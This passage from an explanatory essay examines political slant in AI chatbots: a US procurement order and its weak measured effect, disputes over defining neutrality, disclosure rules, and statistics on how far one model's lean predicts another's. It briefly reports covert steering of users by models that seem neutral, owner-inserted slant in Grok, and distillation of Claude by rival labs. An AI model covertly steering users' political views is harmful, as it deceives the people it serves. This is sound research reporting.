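Claude's refusals are a change, though not to the left or right. When Sonnet 4.5 did choose an option, it sometimes called the choice arbitrary. Brookings suspects that Anthropic added safeguards, but the test can't show what caused the change.

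The timing also limits what the test could find. Brookings discusses the order but not the December guidance, so the testing probably ended before any agency had put the new terms in a contract, when companies had only a general warning. The test also used consumer versions, while the order covers only what agencies buy. A company could give federal customers a different system prompt without changing its public chatbot, and no test of the public chatbot would detect that.

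The deadline for agencies' new policies had passed by June 2026, but OpenAI's model was still far more one-sided than Google's in the Washington Post's test that month. Each model's slant may have shifted somewhat since 2025, but the order hadn't made the two models' slants the same.

The order may have had more effect on what companies publish. It lets companies comply partly by disclosing test results, and OpenAI and Anthropic released their own tests of political bias within four months of it, in October and November 2025. Both had other reasons to publish, so the timing could be a coincidence.

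### Why a test before and after isn't enough

If every American model had moved to the right between Rozado's tests, around the end of 2023, and those by Brookings, the order would be only one of several possible causes. In that time, companies replaced their models, Trump won an election, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologized for "too much censorship" on its platforms. Companies could also have adjusted their models before the order because they expected it.

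A finding of no change has the same weakness. The order might have kept the models from drifting further left, and the comparison couldn't detect that effect.

Researchers usually deal with this by adding a comparison group:

effect of the order = change in models it covers − change in similar models it doesn't cover

In a hypothetical example, if models from companies that sell to the government moved 0.9 points to the right and other models moved 0.7 points to the right over the same period, the estimated effect of the order would be 0.2 points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have moved by the same amount without the order.

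A suitable comparison group for measuring the order's effect is hard to find. Chinese developers don't depend on American federal contracts, but they face political pressures of their own. And if a Chinese model was trained on the answers of an American model that had changed because of the order, both would shift, and subtracting the Chinese model's change from the American model's would hide part of the effect.

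A better test would ask the public and government versions of a model the same questions on the same day. Any consistent difference would have to come from how the company or agency had set up the government version. The test would still miss changes that the company made to both versions. Outsiders generally can't run it because they don't have access to the government version.

### Who gets to define neutrality

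Supporters of the order argue that the government shouldn't spend public money on models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Trump's best example in the order is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Brookings identifies a similar incident with Google's Gemini, possibly caused by overcorrecting for racial bias in training. If so, a company's effort to serve a social goal produced false pictures of history, which a buyer is entitled to reject.

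The argument is stronger for a government than for most buyers. People who dislike ChatGPT's politics can use another chatbot, but when they need an answer from a federal agency, they have to use whatever the agency bought. A purchasing rule also doesn't stop companies from offering other models to the public.

Critics mostly object to letting officials decide what counts as slant. Humphreys sees a contradiction in demanding unbiased AI while dictating how it should treat DEI. The order's definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are research topics as well as political slogans, so a model could mention either in an accurate summary of hiring studies. The order names no corresponding ideology on the right.

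EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, and three other groups told GSA that terms such as "objectivity" had no definition developers could implement or measure. The June draft would also have let the government test models with its own benchmarks. Officials could then declare a model biased by a standard they chose, and a company afraid of losing the contract might change its model to please whichever administration was in office.

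Some critics were closer to the administration's aims. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, warned in its comment on the March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that the clause would undermine its own objectives and Trump's wider AI policy.

GSA's final clause only partly addresses these objections. It removes most of the disputed principles, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and can suspend a model at any time. Officials have kept much of their discretion, while the written standard has become vaguer. The June draft included one useful protection, a requirement that the government explain a finding of non-compliance well enough for the company to respond.

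A future Democratic president could keep the order's wording and name a conservative idea as the example of a dogma, which is a risk even for supporters who trust the present administration with this power. The rule would be safer under any administration if the tests were public. BSA, a software industry group, asked for widely available evaluation methods in place of undisclosed government ones. Companies can train their models to pass a public test, but an agency could reduce that problem by publishing the questions after each round and then replacing them.

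### What the disclosures would reveal

Under Vought's guidance, agencies must always request some basic disclosure documents and may ask for more if they think a planned use requires it.

| Information | When agencies request it | What it could reveal about slant |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy, user guides, contact for complaints | Always | Very little |
| Summary card for the model, system or data | Always | Outline of the training, and bias scores if the company includes them |
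| System prompt and content filters | Optional | Written political instructions and blocked subjects |
| Changes made to comply with other governments' rules | Optional | Censorship that a foreign law requires |
| Bias tests and their methods | Optional | Unequal treatment on the topics tested |
| Changes by a company reselling the model | Optional | Slant added after the original training |

An outsider would learn little about a model's politics from the basic documents and much more from the optional ones. A system prompt could reveal an instruction like the one telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and the question about other governments' rules would be worth asking about a model built on Qwen. Vought's example of a bias test is paired prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic had published a month earlier.

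But all this information goes to the agency, and the guidance doesn't require either the agency or the company to publish it. GSA's March draft would have made the government keep companies' confidential documents secret unless a law required their release. Researchers and voters would learn only what companies chose to make public, as they did before the order.

An agency with every document on the list would still lack important evidence. The guidance doesn't call for the political make-up of the training text, the fine-tuning examples or the instructions to raters, which are the most likely sources of an unintended slant. Graham and colleagues changed GPT-4.1's politics by fine-tuning it on advice about corporate bonds and bank loans, yet a company that did this could honestly report that it had encoded no ideological judgment.

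Test results from different companies may not be comparable, because each company can choose its own questions and scoring. An agency comparing two vendors would need to give both models the same test.

Disclosures can also arrive too late. GSA's final clause gives a contractor seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, but the faulty instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts were live for only 16 hours.

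## When one model's slant is evidence about another

One model's slant is evidence about another's to the extent that the same cause acts on both. Nearly every model is trained on left-leaning web text, but Musk's edits to Grok's system prompt changed only Grok, and the federal order applies only to models that US agencies buy.

### How far each cause reaches

| Cause of the slant | Other models it reaches | Case that shows it |
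|---|---|---|
| Training text | Models trained on similar text, in any country | Chinese state media appear in American models' training text and probably make their answers in Chinese more favourable to China |
| Preference training | Models trained on the same ratings, though the base model also matters | Llama and Qwen models changed their opinions when the better-rated and worse-rated answers clearly disagreed |
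| Copying from another model | Models trained on that model's answers | Models trained on WildChat apparently picked up GPT-3.5's neutral answers |
| Law | Models whose makers must obey it, and models built on those | Chinese models refuse sensitive questions, and some Japanese versions of them still follow Beijing's line |
| Owner's instruction | Usually only that owner's product | xAI edited Grok's system prompt in 2025 |
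| Test design | Every model that takes the test, but only in that test | GPT-5.5 and Claude became much less one-sided without the Washington Post's system prompt |

Two companies could use the same preference ratings and still produce models with different values, because the reward model that learns from the ratings starts out as a language model with tendencies of its own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. In one comparison, the same developer had used the same ratings to train one reward model on Gemma and another on Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version scored variants of "love" highest, while the Llama version favored variants of "freedom".

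Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. This suggests that two models with the same raters may not share a slant if their base models differ, although a preference for "freedom" over "love" isn't a position on taxes or abortion.

Copying can connect companies that otherwise have little in common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers in some of its exchanges. If so, Claude's judgments may have influenced which answers DeepSeek's training rewarded.

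DeepSeek also reportedly asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to sensitive queries about dissidents and party leaders. A developer can thus copy another model's skills and also use that model to help it comply with a law that doesn't apply to the model's maker. When there is evidence of copying, a shared slant is more likely on subjects that the second developer has no reason to change, such as American health care, than on Tiananmen.

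Copying may also pass traits between a wider range of models than the owl experiments suggested. In those experiments, a hidden trait generally passed only between models with the same base. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the models don't need the same starting weights, training text, size or architecture. But some of its models had only 160 million weights, and in part of the work they learned from another model's probabilities for each next word. Those probabilities contain much more information than the finished text a rival company can usually collect, so the finding doesn't show how much slant passes between commercial models.

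### Splitting a score into four parts

A simple model can show how much one test result should change a reader's expectations about another model. Suppose a test scores two models, A and B, on a scale where 0 is the centre and negative numbers are left. Each score is the sum of four parts:

score = shared lean + own lean + test effect + noise

The shared lean is common to all the models, for example because they are trained on web text. The own lean is what a particular maker or owner adds, deliberately or not. These two make up a model's true lean. The test effect is a shift that the test causes in every model's results, for example through a 30-word limit. Noise is everything else, including chance and any unusual reaction one model has to one test.

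Before seeing any results, suppose that each part is 0 on average, follows a bell curve and is unrelated to the others. Suppose also that the variance, which measures how widely a part's values spread, is 4 for the shared lean, 1 for the own lean, 4 for the test effect and 1 for noise, for a total of 10. These numbers are invented.

If model A scores −5, the best prediction for model B is

prediction = A's score × (variance of the parts they have in common / total variance of A's score)

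Both models' scores on the same test include the shared lean and the test effect, so the predicted score for B is −5 × 8/10 = −4. B's true lean doesn't include the test effect and has only the shared lean in common with A's score, so the predicted true lean is −5 × 4/10 = −2. Model B will probably look almost as slanted as model A on this test, but half of B's predicted score comes from the test. Even A's true lean is probably only about −2.5, because the test effect and noise account for half of the variance in its score.

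The prediction for B is also uncertain. B's true lean has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of about 1.8, so there is about an 86 percent chance that B leans left.

Now suppose an owner deliberately tuned model A. The owner could have pushed it far in either direction, so the variance of A's own lean is much larger, say 30. The total becomes 39, and the predicted true lean of B shrinks to −5 × 4/39, or about −0.5. The chance that B leans left is only about 59 percent, compared with 50 percent before the test. A's score is as extreme as before, but the tuning probably explains most of it, so the score is weak evidence of anything A shares with B.

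This reasoning assumes that B is not built on A. If another company builds B on A and keeps A's political training, B also shares A's own lean, and its predicted true lean is −5 × 34/39, or about −4.4. A deliberately tuned model is therefore very good evidence about models built directly on it, even though it is poor evidence about its competitors.

### Adding more models and more tests

Testing more models averages out their own leans, but not a test effect that they all share. For *n* models that each take *m* tests,

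variance of the average score = 4 + 1/n + 4/m + 1/(nm)

The terms in this variance are the shared lean, the models' own leans, the test effects and the noise. The predicted true lean of a model outside the group is the average score times 4, divided by the variance.

| Evidence, if the average score is −5 | Predicted true lean of another model |
|---|---|
| One model, one test | −2.0 |
| Ten models, one test | −2.4 |
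| One model, four tests | −3.2 |
| Ten models, four tests | −3.9 |

In this example, giving one model three more tests is more informative than giving nine more models the same test, because the invented test effect is as large as the shared lean. If the test effect were small, adding models would help more.

Researchers who use panels of judge models have measured a similar problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The models tended to get the same pairs wrong. To calculate how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

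effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number of judges is 2.2. The panel beat its best member on only one of the three main datasets, by 0.2 percentage points. The same calculation for human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8, so their errors also overlapped, but much less.

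The formula also applies to the political example. When a score is used to measure the shared lean, its error consists of the model's own lean, the test effect and noise, with a total variance of 6. The test effect accounts for 4 of that and is the same for all ten models, so their errors correlate at 0.67. Ten models that take the same test therefore provide only as much evidence about the shared lean as 1.4 independent measurements.

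Real scores fit the invented numbers reasonably well. The 24 chat models that Rozado tested averaged −3.7 on the economic scale of the Political Compass, with a variance of about 3 (a standard deviation of 1.7). That variance corresponds to own lean plus noise, which add up to 2 in the example. The average combines the shared lean and the test effect, and no single questionnaire can show how much comes from each.

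The prediction that nearly all models lean left is safer for some questionnaires than for others. Among the other questionnaires Rozado used, the models' average was 2.1 standard deviations left of centre on the Political Compass economic scale, but only 1.1 on the left-right scale of the Political Coordinates Test. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2 percent of similar models would land right of centre on the first scale and about 14 percent on the second.

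### Why the models in the news are unusual

The formula assumes that nobody chose model A because of its score. In practice, people often hear about a model's politics because the result was surprising. An article about AI bias is more likely to lead with the 80 percent for OpenAI's model than with the 7 percent for Google's, and a chatbot that gives dull answers about elections probably won't make the news.

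In the invented example, each model's own lean and the noise together give scores on one test a standard deviation of about 1.4. Out of 20 models, the furthest left will on average score about 2.6 points left of the group's average, even if nobody has tuned it. Suppose a reporter tests 20 models and writes only about the furthest left, which scored −5. Because of that selection, the predicted score for a model outside the group is about −2.2 instead of −4, and its predicted true lean is about −1.1 instead of −2.

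Readers can correct for this selection if they know how many models the reporter tested and how the others did, so full tables, like the ones published for the Washington Post's test, are much more useful than a single striking figure. Correcting is harder when the selection is informal, as when X users post screenshots of Grok's worst answers and not its ordinary ones.

People also select tests. A critic who tries several prompts and publishes the one with the most lopsided answers has selected for a large test effect. Other models may well show the same lean under that prompt, which makes the result look more general than it is.

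### Possible tuning and actual tuning

Graham and colleagues showed that tuning can shift a model's slant by moving GPT-4.1 far to the right with 100 answers about music, and nothing suggests that doing this takes rare skill. Prompts can also shift the slant of most models. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, 12 ideological roles to play. The role a model was playing explained about 90 percent of the differences in scores.

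Whether other companies have tuned their models depends on whether their owners have motives and freedom to act similar to Musk's. Musk complained publicly about Grok's answers and promised to fix one of them by the next morning. An owner who cares as much about politics and faces as few internal checks could easily do the same. A company that sells to both Democrats and Republicans has a commercial reason not to favour either party openly, and a company whose staff must approve changes to the system prompt can't make them as fast.

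Chinese law gives developers a motive to censor and limits their freedom to refuse. Censorship in DeepSeek's model is fairly strong evidence that Alibaba censors Qwen, because both companies must obey the same rules. Grok's case is much weaker evidence about OpenAI. It is stronger evidence about Gab's Arya, another chatbot whose owner publicly promised to correct its politics.

Crude tuning carries a high risk of exposure. Grok brought up "white genocide" under a post about baseball, and users noticed immediately. To avoid attention, a developer could instead make small changes to which arguments come first, which claims get a caveat and how warmly the model describes each side. Phan and colleagues point out that each of these choices can be defensible, so the bias is visible only across many answers. They also found that leading models' answers were often indistinguishable from those of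 a model told to seem neutral while covertly steering the user. Researchers might therefore detect a slant with a careful test and still not know whether anyone intended it.

For this reason, the absence of reports is weak reassurance unless users would probably have noticed the tuning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance that a company has tuned its model's politics. If the tuning would be crude enough for users to notice 90 percent of the time, a year without reports lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If it would be so subtle that users would notice only 10 percent of the time, the chance is still about 18 percent.

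For the same reason, the known cases are only limited evidence of how common tuning is. Outsiders can find cases like Grok and Arya, so counting them gives only a minimum. There is no good way to estimate how many subtle cases the count misses, and it would be wrong to assume either that there are few or that there are many.

### The case that models are near-copies

Researchers disagree about how much models differ politically. On one view, models share such a strong lean that they are close to copies of one another, and it hardly matters which company's model someone uses. Barmettler calls the apparent variety of models a "diversity illusion", because models from five countries gave such similar answers to the Swiss questionnaire. On the left-right axis, the models' average position was 3.6 standard deviations from the centre of the Swiss parliament, where the standard deviation is that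 of the models' own positions.

Models resemble one another in their written answers as well as on questionnaires. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan checked which side's argument came first in the answers of six models, including Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. The left-wing argument came first in 52 to 61 percent of answers on the economic axis, and the libertarian argument came first in 55 to 68 percent on the social axis. Grok 4 was the closest to an even split on economics, but it still put the left-wing argument first in more than half of its answers.

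Models may also grow more alike as they improve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared how models of different sizes choose between outcomes and found that larger models had more similar preferences. It also found that most current models' political values were highly clustered. The paper suggests pretraining data as the main cause, but its comparison could not test that hypothesis.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in factual mistakes. The study used hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

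Some of that agreement is expected, because wrong options on exams are often meant to be tempting. People who got a question wrong would also tend to choose the same answer. Factual errors are only indirect evidence about politics, but the finding makes it more plausible that models from different companies also share a political lean.

The correlations reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) are poor evidence that AI models think alike. The paper found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast produces a high correlation by itself. Two forecasters who picked probabilities completely at random would have errors that correlate at 0.75 if half the events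 happened.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with the same phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. Even when answers to the same request expressed different ideas, they passed the original similarity threshold 20 to 32 percent of the time. Ordinary answers to the same request passed it two to three times as often. Some similarity probably remains after this correction, but much less than the first comparison implied.

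The same problem can affect political comparisons. Two answers about rent caps will both mention landlords, tenants and supply, so a general similarity measure could rate them as near-copies even if one supports a cap and the other opposes it. Researchers need to compare the answers' positions and emphasis, as the studies of Swiss politics and written answers did.

### The case that makers' choices dominate

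The opposing view is that a model's politics depends mostly on who made it. Buyl and colleagues found that models differ between regions and companies, and conclude that a model's stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview. They also found that Chinese models intended for international users differ from those intended for domestic users. This is hard to explain by a shared national culture, and suggests that developers adapt a model's values to its market.

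Differences between models are also consistent across questionnaires. When Sakhawat and colleagues compared three questionnaires, a model that scored further left than others on one economic scale nearly always did so on the other two, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. If the models were near-copies that differed only by chance, their order would change between questionnaires.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) provides the clearest recent example of a model whose slant differs from the others'. It tests eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, each with four stages of growing pressure. In one, police install AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group asks the model's character to sue, crime falls, and finally the system falsely flags the character as a suspect. At each stage, the model describes its thoughts and feelings and decides what to do.

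Three judge models rated the answers on ten traits, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models scored on the left and fairly close together, between about 25 and 39 in one set of results and between 14 and 28 in another. Only Grok scored on the right. Its score appears in the paper as −7.8, −17.8 and −22.7, and Khetan and Khetan report that −7.8 is not significantly different from zero.

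The judges gave a deliberately balanced answer a score of +15.5, however, so zero isn't neutral on this scale. Measured from that answer rather than from zero, the other seven models lean less to the left, and one of them doesn't lean left at all in the second set of results. Grok is at least 23 points to the right of the balanced answer.

Two of the ten traits are also more about style than politics. "Moral certainty" counts as right-wing and "nuanced pragmatism" as left-wing, so a model that speaks bluntly will look more conservative. Grok scored much higher than the others on moral certainty. Leaving out both traits changes its score from −17.8 to about −10, while the other models end up between about 15 and 25. Grok's bluntness therefore explains a large part of its score, but not why the score is negative when all the others are positive.

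Grok's results also varied more between scenarios than any other model's, so its average is a poor guide to its position on a single issue. Both Grok and Claude opposed a $25 minimum wage. All eight models supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk, and none clearly supported teaching gender theory to elementary school students. The opinions that models share needn't all be left-wing, and an outlier can still agree with the other models on some issues.

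### Why both sides can cite large numbers

Each side can point to studies in which the choice of model explains nearly all of the variation, or almost none of it.

| Study | What varied besides the model | Share of variation explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sakhawat and colleagues | The opening sentence of an English prompt | Over 90% |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | 16 languages and 14 topics | 12% |
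| Bućan and colleagues | 12 ideological roles, or no role | Under 3% |

As in the dispute over wording, these figures don't contradict one another, because the model's share depends on what else varies. Telling a model to play an authoritarian moves its score so far that the differences between models look tiny. A share under 3 percent shows that all seven models follow such instructions, but not that they would give the same answers without them.

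The 12 percent is a share of the systematic variation, which made up only an eighth of the total. The rest was variation among passages one model wrote on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the requests were worded differently. Amayuelas and colleagues also placed each neutral passage relative to the model's own arguments, so they could miss a company whose model wrote everything further left. The figure is therefore good evidence that models react to languages in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they have the same politics.

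The near-copies view is strongest on which way models lean. On American and European domestic issues, an untested mainstream model probably leans left, whichever company made it. The other view is stronger on how a model behaves when someone uses it. OpenAI's and Google's models leaned the same way on the Political Compass but were at opposite ends of the Washington Post's test. Companies' choices also clearly matter more when an owner or a government wants a particular answer.

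The disagreement is about how large the formula's variance for each model's own lean is compared with the variance of the shared lean. That ratio depends on the questions asked. It is low for the Swiss questionnaire and would be high for questions about Tiananmen. It can also rise when a new owner takes an interest in a model's politics.

### What to check before generalizing

Kim and colleagues found that, on the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs did, after allowing for features such as accuracy. On the smaller leaderboard, the difference was only 2 points. A shared maker is therefore some evidence that two models are similar, but it can't replace testing the second model, as the results for Google's two models in the Oversight Board's test showed.

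The version matters for the same reason. Phan and colleagues scored Grok 4.1 Fast almost twice as high as Grok 4.3 for even-handed rhetoric. A product name such as "ChatGPT" or "Grok" can refer to a dozen models over two years, and a news story about one of them may be out of date by the time someone reads it. System prompts can change even when the version number stays the same.

Products from different companies may also share a base model. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a base design raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 points, slightly more than sharing a maker did. Companies don't always disclose the connection. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong, though they knew of no public statement that the two were related. Agreement that close suggests a common origin,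 which would make one model's slant strong evidence about the other's.

The topic should match too, because findings about a broad average are most reliable when the new question resembles the ones in the test. A left-leaning answer about health care doesn't predict what DeepSeek's model will write about Taiwan, and Claude's opposition to a $25 minimum wage shows that a model's position on one economic issue can differ from its overall lean.

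Amayuelas and colleagues found no language in which models consistently leaned one way, so a simple adjustment can't correct for language. Answers in two languages could be far apart on one topic and close together, or in the opposite order, on another. Language made the most difference on democracy and gender and the least on renewable energy. An English test of a model is therefore weak evidence about what a user in Thailand will read. For some topics, it may predict another model's English answers better than it predicts the same model's answers in Thai.

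Finally, the test has to resemble the use that a reader cares about. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared multiple-choice answers with written ones from the same seven models. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 71 percent of cases, so inferring the direction of a model's written answer from its multiple-choice answer would have been wrong nearly three times in ten. Sakhawat and colleagues found an even weaker connection between tasks, since a model's questionnaire scores didn't significantly predict its errors in judging the slant of news articles.
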